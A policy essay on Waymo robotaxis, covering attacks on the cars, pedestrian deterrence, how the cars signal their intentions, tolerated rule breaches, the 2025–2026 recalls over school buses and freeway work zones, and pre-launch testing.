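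In June 2025 people burned several Waymos in Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids. Fortune (2025) also reported damage to dumpsters and the looting of a store. Ticong reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests* that the company had "no reason to believe" anyone had singled out its cars, some of which had been dropping off passengers nearby. Whatever a crowd's motive, it can easily burn an empty car that will not drive through it.

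Other attackers acted alone. Prosecutors charged a woman with 17 felony counts over slashed tyres in San Francisco, KQED reported in *Suspect in 17 Waymo Tire-Slashings Was Caught by Robotaxis' Cameras*. In July 2026 Los Angeles police arrested a man after a bystander filmed an attack on a Waymo in East Hollywood, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). Neither arrest shows whether the person had a grievance against the cars.

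Damage to an empty car costs the company money, but the cars' caution is a much more serious problem when somebody is inside. On May 9, 2026, two men attacked a Waymo in San Francisco while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. The car stayed where it was after one of them grabbed its bumper, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that the men shattered the windshield. Watson couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car, and he thought his life was in danger.

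The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage, had described passengers in a similar position two months earlier. A human driver might have reversed away or driven off, at some risk to the attackers. A car that never does so lets attackers trap its passengers, which nobody had in mind when designing it to protect pedestrians.

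### What a penalty would deter

In theory, people who cross for convenience should be the easiest to deter. Suppose a man values his time at $24 an hour and saves 30 seconds by stepping in front of a robotaxi, a gain of 20 cents. If the police catch one such crossing in a thousand, a $200 fine cancels the gain on average. If they catch one in ten thousand, the fine has to be $2,000, which most people would think absurd for crossing a road.

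The cars' cameras could raise the chance of being caught, but a photograph is of little use unless the police can identify the person in it. California's relaxed jaywalking law also already limits when police can stop someone for crossing this way.

A fine would probably do less to deter someone testing a car out of curiosity, who isn't weighing the fine against time saved and may do it only once. A visible officer or attendant might be a stronger deterrent, particularly in the first weeks of a new service. The worst cases, in which someone repeatedly baits a car, would be easier to prove than a single crossing because repetition is good evidence of intent.

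Protesters who put cones on cars to draw attention to a decision may welcome a court case. A heavier penalty might still discourage casual supporters, but it would not resolve their complaint. The severe penalties for arson did not stop crowds from burning robotaxis in San Francisco and Los Angeles. A special offence for attacking robotaxis would have added little deterrence in Los Angeles, where people were rioting about something else and could expect to disappear into the crowd.

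Penalties look most useful against repeat offenders. In the San Francisco tyre case, investigators said footage from the robotaxis led them to the suspect. In another case, Barmann reports, police arrested a man over four incidents. Elsewhere, existing law seems to have gone unused. San Francisco police recorded the attack on Watson's car only as "malicious mischief". Waymo refused to give him its video without a formal legal request, and the police could not seek a warrant for it unless the company wanted to press charges. Requiring the company to hand over footage when someone attacks an occupied car would change this, whereas a longer maximum sentence would not.

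The attacks on Waymo's cars in Denver are a better argument for a new rule. In *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, Stumpf reported in December 2026 that police suspected one man of blocking the cars with his Toyota and traffic cones, then throwing eggs at them, in about 30 attacks since Waymo launched there in September. Police had photographs, video and the Toyota's registration, but a spokesperson for the prosecutors said they did not believe a crime had occurred, because there was no damage. Waymo replied that it had to take the cars off the road and pay up to $2,000 to clean them.

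The authorities were still investigating, and a law on obstructing traffic may cover him. If it does not, a narrow new offence of deliberately trapping a vehicle would cover cases like his. It should protect a bus or a delivery van as much as a robotaxi. It would apply to someone who sets up cones around a car, but it need not affect anyone who crosses the road in front of one.

### Whether traffic has seized up

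San Francisco is a reasonable place to look for the gridlock that Millard-Ball predicted, because Waymo has a large fleet there, residents have had years to learn how the cars behave, and police have limited power to stop jaywalkers. Pedestrians have not brought the service to a halt. Waymo's ridership in California has reached a record, which would be surprising if pedestrians regularly made the cars too slow to be useful.

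This does not refute the prediction, since Millard-Ball was writing about streets where most cars drive themselves. Robotaxis are a small part of San Francisco's traffic, so anyone who steps into the road without looking will probably step in front of a human driver. A fair test would measure how often people cross in front of traffic on the same streets as the share of self-driving cars rises, and how long each car waits. Ride totals don't show whether passengers face short delays.

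Robotaxis have blocked traffic in the city at least twice, but for other reasons. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars could not get through intersections where the signals had failed and blocked the streets. On July 4, 2026, they struggled with the crowds at a fireworks show. Barmann quotes a letter from the mayor, Daniel Lurie, saying that the cars "became immobilized in travel lanes" and brought traffic to a standstill.

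Two days before Lurie's letter, Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, had blamed Waymo for the July jams. Waymo answered that it had successfully served other large events, including the Super Bowl, which Millard-Ball had imagined ending in gridlock.

The July jam comes closest to his forecast, because a dense crowd on foot was part of the problem. But the cars were too hesitant for the crowd leaving the fireworks, whether or not anyone was playing chicken with them, and fining pedestrians would not have got the cars moving. Lurie asked the state to make Waymo prove that its cars could "keep people moving" before it deployed them in such conditions.

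## Whether cars can be designed to behave as people expect

Mayor Lurie's demand that Waymo's cars "keep people moving" was about how the cars drive, which a company can change without a new law. Engineers can make a self-driving car easier for other people to deal with by using its speed and position to show what it will do next, fitting lights or displays to the outside, adjusting how readily it gives way, and arranging for a person to help it remotely.

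### How a car can show what it will do

Suppose a woman is standing at a crosswalk without a signal as a robotaxi approaches at 30 mph. The software estimates whether she wants to cross. If the car is going to let her, it can brake early and gently, so that she sees it slow down while it is still far away. It can then stop a few metres short of the crosswalk and stay there until she has crossed. A car that brakes late and hard may also stop in time, but she won't know that until the last moment. A car's position can also show what it is about to do. If it moves out well before it reaches a cyclist, the driver behind can see that it is about to overtake.

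People seem to read these movements fairly well. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which the driver wore a car-seat costume so that the car looked empty. Pedestrians could generally tell from the car's motion whether it would stop.

Andrew Ng wanted Drive.ai's cars to carry display panels on the outside. A panel can show a pedestrian that the car is stopping or that she can cross. The second message is riskier because the company controls only its own car. If she crosses when the robotaxi shows a green light, a human driver in the next lane may still hit her.

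Engineers also have to choose how sure the software must be that someone wants to cross before the car gives way. Suppose robotaxis pass 1,000 people standing near the kerb in a day, and 100 of them want to cross. With a cautious setting, the cars might stop for 99 of the 100, but also for 300 people who were only waiting for a bus or looking at their phones. With a bolder setting, they might stop for 90 of the 100 and for 50 of the others. The bolder setting would avoid 250 needless stops that hold up the traffic behind, but the cars would drive past nine more people who expected them to stop. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, but until it is available, reducing one means accepting more of the other.

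When a Waymo car's software can't resolve a situation, it can send a question to a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path. The software still does the driving. This works well as long as few cars need help at once. If 1,000 cars each send one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about eight workers are busy at any time. If each car sends a question every five minutes, the company needs 100. Something like this happened during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation, and that a spike in requests caused delays that added to the jams.

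### Driving style and trust

Jayaraman and colleagues tested how driving style affects pedestrians' trust. Thirty people, 28 of them students, wore virtual reality headsets and walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. They carried balls across a two-lane street, a task meant to distract them from the experiment's real subject. Driverless cars approached at 35 mph. The defensive cars reacted to a pedestrian from 50 metres away and stopped 3 metres short. The aggressive cars reacted from 10 metres and stopped 1 metre short, and cars with a normal style fell in between.

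Participants trusted the cars less when the driving seemed more aggressive, and more when the crossing had a traffic signal. Driving style affected trust less at a signal, presumably because people expected even an aggressive car to obey a red light. The size of the effect is unclear because the paper's text and table give different figures.

The aggressive car was also worse than an impatient driver. The researchers limited its braking to 8 metres per second squared, and a car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second) would then need

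15.6² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 15 metres

to stop. It did not react until 10 metres. The simulated cars always stopped for people in the road, but a real car with those settings could have hit someone. Participants had good reason to distrust it, so the result says little about a car that drives briskly but leaves itself room to stop.

More trust was not always safer, since participants who trusted the cars more crossed closer to them and spent more time jaywalking. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that a car could estimate how much pedestrians trust it and drive more aggressively when they trust it too much. A company would find that hard to defend because it would be frightening people on purpose, including some who had judged the car correctly.

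### Displays and older pedestrians

Older people may gain the most from a display, because many find it hard to judge the speed of an approaching car. Bellet, Laurent and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, tested this in France with 20 younger people (average age 25) and 20 older people (average age 67). Each person watched a self-driving car give way in eight different ways, both from the pavement in virtual reality and from a seat in a driving simulator, and rated the safety of each stop from 0 to 100. Some people started on the pavement and others in the simulator.

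Everybody preferred a car that stopped 5 metres away to one that stopped 2 metres away. The two age groups disagreed about emergency braking, in which the car braked over only 8 metres. When the car stopped 5 metres away, older pedestrians rated this braking 67 and younger ones 51. The older group's rating was 36 points lower from inside the car, where they could feel the braking. Older pedestrians seem to have had trouble seeing from the pavement how abrupt the stop was. Someone who mistakes an emergency stop for a calm one may step out in front of a car that could barely stop.

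The researchers then added symbols on the car's grille and a crosswalk of light on the road, which blinked amber while the car slowed and turned green once it had stopped. With the display, older pedestrians' acceptance of the cars rose from 56 to 93 out of 100, and younger pedestrians' acceptance rose from 72 to about the same level. The display also brought the two groups' safety ratings closer together.

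The increase to 93 probably overstates the display's effect. Participants compared cars with and without the display after trying it, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to hear. They didn't have to cross the road, and because they always saw the cars without the display first, practice may explain some of the change in the safety ratings.

In Hungary, Zhanguzhinova, Makó and colleagues showed 51 people aged 15 to 70 a virtual car with a red or green light on its bumper (*Communication between Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians*, 2023). When the car approached at 15 km/h and stopped, 80% indicated they would cross while it was stationary with the green light on. Age made no significant difference. But the light turned green just as the car stopped, and nobody saw the same car without a light, so participants may have been responding to the car stopping rather than to the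 light.

Zhanguzhinova and colleagues also cite a study in which about a quarter of the participants had no idea what a light display meant. This problem would be worse if every company chose its own colours and symbols. Blind pedestrians can't use a display, so they need a sound or a car that stops reliably. The evidence supports adding a simple, standard signal that the car is stopping to early braking, but not letting a company use a display to make up for late braking.

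### Small breaches that people expect

A self-driving car can be lawful and predictable and still frustrate other road users. Human drivers edge over a stop line to see past a van, cross a painted line to get round a delivery lorry, and drive slightly over the speed limit, and police mostly ignore it. An engineer who wants a self-driving car to do the same has to decide in advance which rules it will break and write that into the software, where a regulator can find it.

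In November 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on reforming the law, asked the public whether a self-driving car should be able to mount the pavement to avoid a collision, to let an emergency vehicle pass or to keep traffic flowing. They also asked whether it should be allowed to exceed the speed limit by the margin that police usually tolerate, and whether it could ever be acceptable for a car to "edge through" pedestrians, so that anyone who did not move would face some chance of injury.

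Whether a self-driving car should mount the pavement depends on the purpose. Rolling onto an empty pavement at walking pace to let an ambulance through may help to save a life at almost no risk. But if a car does it to keep traffic flowing, it shifts an inconvenience from drivers to pedestrians, and a fleet might do this on hundreds of narrow streets a day.

Designing a car to edge through pedestrians is harder. If it creeps forward but always stops before it touches anyone, people will learn that they can safely stay in its way, as the crossing game predicts. Edging forward will keep clearing a path only if the car really will hit people who don't move, so some of them will get hurt. A regulator could hardly approve that to save a passenger a few minutes. The case for allowing it is stronger when the passenger is in danger, as Sherman Watson was in San Francisco, but the software would then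 have to tell attackers from bystanders. It would be safer to require a remote worker to answer within seconds and decide whether the car can get away without hitting anyone.

Regulators may object to a car's software breaking a traffic rule, even one that many drivers break. Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving system had a feature that let cars roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if the software detected nobody nearby. The US regulator, NHTSA, objected, and in early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and removed the feature with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature.

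There are two reasons to forbid software to roll through stop signs, even though this may seem unfair when people do it every day. Tesla made that choice for thousands of cars, whereas a driver makes it for one car at one junction. The stop also protects people whom the driver or the software has failed to notice. A rule that lets the car roll when its sensors detect nobody removes that protection whenever they miss someone.

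Waymo has made its cars drive more like people do. Its early cars were known for hesitating, and in late 2025 a product director told the Wall Street Journal that the company was making its cars "confidently assertive" to fit in better with traffic. A car that takes a gap any careful driver would take breaks no law, and may be easier for other drivers to predict. But the way people usually drive can also be illegal. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and could not ticket it under the law at the time.

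Experts on self-driving cars seem fairly relaxed about small breaches of traffic rules. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of them, mostly from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain, for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. The experts watched a video of a car stuck behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A double yellow line forbade overtaking, but the opposite lane was empty and the passenger was at risk of being late for a meeting. Only one expert, the only specialist in law, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others said it should cross the line.

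The result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers asked what the car would do next, and only some of the experts also said what it should do. Some assumed that the passenger could take the wheel, which is impossible in many robotaxis. Still, the experts clearly treated safety as essential and obedience to traffic law as something that other goals could sometimes outweigh.

One expert pointed out that British law lets drivers cross a solid centre line to overtake a cyclist travelling at under 10 mph. Several American states make a similar exception. Writing the exception into law removes the conflict between obeying the rule and driving as people expect, and it benefits human drivers too. Regulators could deal with other common breaches by stating when a driver or a self-driving car may commit them. If nobody is willing to defend an exception in public, the car should obey the rule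 and its passengers should accept the delay.

### Failures that nobody wanted

The conflict between law and custom explains few of the failures that led to Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026. Law and custom agree that a driver should stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, keep out of closed lanes, obey a police officer and stay out of floodwater.

In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing its buses. Waymo updated its software late that year and issued a recall, but most of the violations happened after it said the remedy was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the fix had failed.

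An annual survey by state school-transport officials suggests that American drivers also illegally pass stopped school buses, about 40 million times a year, or roughly 12 times for every million miles driven. There is no comparable rate for Waymo, so we can't conclude from the incidents that its cars are worse than people. But children and bus drivers have to be able to rely on a car stopping, and a company that announces a fix gives them a reason to expect that its cars will stop.

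In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026) counts at least 13 cases. Waymo restricted freeway driving for a time and issued a recall in June.

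By the autumn the cars were back on freeways, and they made the same kind of mistake in eight more incidents between October 1 and November 6. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo changed its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

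Starting November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the department's spokesperson called the driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". He also cited a car that had tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Rivers (2026) writes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that this car briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets and recalled all 4,488 of its cars.

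A second November recall concerned officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer, and the car was in a collision. A human driver told to wait will normally keep waiting if a lorry passes in front of the officer. The software likewise has to recognise an instruction and keep following it when the officer is out of view.

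| Situation | What went wrong | Waymo's response | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Cars passed stopped buses with flashing red lights | Software update in late 2025 | Most violations came after the update |
| Flooded roads | Cars drove into floodwater | Recall in 2026, with limits on where the cars could drive | Limits avoid the problem but do not solve it |
| Freeway work zones, spring | At least 13 entries | Restrictions and a recall in June | At least 11 more entries in October and November |
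| Freeway work zones, autumn | 11 entries | No freeway driving | Waymo is still working on a fix |
| Officers directing traffic | One collision after the car lost sight of an officer | Software update finished on November 6 | Too early to judge |

Emergency crews have complained about self-driving cars for years, but there has been no recall over this problem. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, called on companies to stop their cars interfering with first responders. He said in a Bloomberg interview, republished by Claims Journal, that crews arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". Fire crews need a car that leaves when someone waves it away, and new penalties and planned federal tests may put more pressure on the companies.

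The recalls weaken one of the best arguments for self-driving fleets, that a company can correct a fault in every car at once. A company can do this only if it has understood the fault. Because the cars run the same software, several can also make the same mistake in the same place, as three did on November 9.

Waymo reports no injuries or collisions in the 11 autumn work-zone incidents, but so few incidents are weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if each entry into a work zone had a one in five chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of 11 in a row without one. The incidents also do not show up in Waymo's injury figures, which remain very good, so a regulator who looked only at injuries would have had no reason to act until a car hit a road worker.

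The restrictions worked as a stopgap. Waymo could take its whole fleet off the freeways within days, which no government could do with careless human drivers, and its service on city streets continued. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company was working with state officials to resume freeway driving. The ban will stay until Waymo shows the department that it has an effective fix.

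### Whose expectations count

Even perfect software would disappoint someone, because people want conflicting things from the car. In the video that Suryana and colleagues used, the passenger wants to arrive on time. The cyclist wants the car to keep its distance, whether it follows or overtakes. Drivers behind want it to get moving, and anyone coming the other way wants it to stay in its lane.

Some of these wishes are easier to reconcile than they look. A few experts worried that a car following close behind would make the cyclist nervous, and took this as a reason to overtake. The car could instead drop back, which would help the cyclist without breaking any law, but people would still be delayed. If the car follows for half a mile at 15 mph when it could have driven at 30, the trip takes a minute longer. With one person in the car and five in the cars behind, that adds up to six minutes.

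Now suppose that overtaking across the line has a one in a million chance of killing someone with 40 years left to live. Forty years is about 21 million minutes, so the expected loss is 21 minutes, and waiting is better. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected loss is about 2 minutes, and overtaking looks better. Nobody has measured the real chance, and an expert can't work it out from a feeling that the road looks clear. The calculation also doesn't show that the cyclist and the oncoming driver would bear much of the risk while others saved the time.

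A company can lose passengers who complain about slow journeys, so it has a reason to make its cars drive more boldly, even if that unsettles pedestrians, who are not its customers. Even the same person may want different things inside a car and outside it. Bellet's older participants judged an emergency stop far more harshly from inside the car than from the pavement, so a company that tuned its braking only to passengers' comfort would not know how everyone else would judge it.

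A reasonable order of priority would put safety first, with equal weight for people inside and outside the car. The car should then follow the law, including any exceptions written into it. Among safe and lawful options, it should count everyone's delay equally, so that a minute of its passenger's time is worth no more than a minute of a bus passenger's. Comfort and local customs would come last. This order would sometimes annoy passengers, and cities should be able to adjust the lower priorities to suit their streets. One expert in the study wanted cars to adapt to local customs about who gives way, while another said they should obey the rules at roundabouts even where local drivers do not. These views are compatible if cars follow custom only when the law and safety allow it.

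### What a company can prove before launch

People who want the cars to be acceptable first can reasonably ask for proof that the cars behave acceptably in any situation a company can stage. A test track can have a school bus with flashing lights, a closed lane marked only by cones, a flooded dip in the road, and an officer who steps behind a lorry after telling the car to stop. The regulator should vary these scenes without warning so that the company cannot train its software to pass one version. The local fire service should practise moving the cars. Older people, children and blind people should try any display before the company relies on it.

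Before launch, a company should also publish which traffic rules its cars will break on purpose and when they will do so. It should say how many remote workers will be on duty and how the fleet would operate if every traffic signal in the city failed at once.

None of this would reveal a fault that appears only in rare conditions. A trial of 50 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, covers about 1.4 million miles in six months. A fault that occurs on average once per million miles would have about a 75% chance of appearing in the trial. A fault that occurs once per ten million miles would have about a 13% chance, but a fleet the size of Waymo's in California would encounter it about three times in a quarter. Some failures will therefore emerge only after a service has grown, however carefully the regulator tested it.

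How people will adapt to the cars can also be learned only on real roads, because participants in a half-hour experiment are meeting the cars for the first time. After a year, pedestrians may rely on the cars slowing early, and the company may then remove that behavior in a software update. Drivers may likewise expect a pause that the cars no longer make. A city could check for this by surveying people outside the cars and measuring near misses before and after each major change in driving style.

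A company also needs to test a fix on the road before claiming that it works. Waymo's cars had 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days. If nothing had improved, the fleet would have about four in a fortnight, and the chance of having none would be around 2%. Two weeks without an incident would be weaker evidence than that figure implies, because it assumes the incidents were independent, and they were not, since three happened on one day. A longer trial would be better, with an employee at the wheel ready to brake at each closure. The cars should go back to driving without an employee only after that trial, on a few stretches of freeway at first, with every new entry into a closed lane made public.
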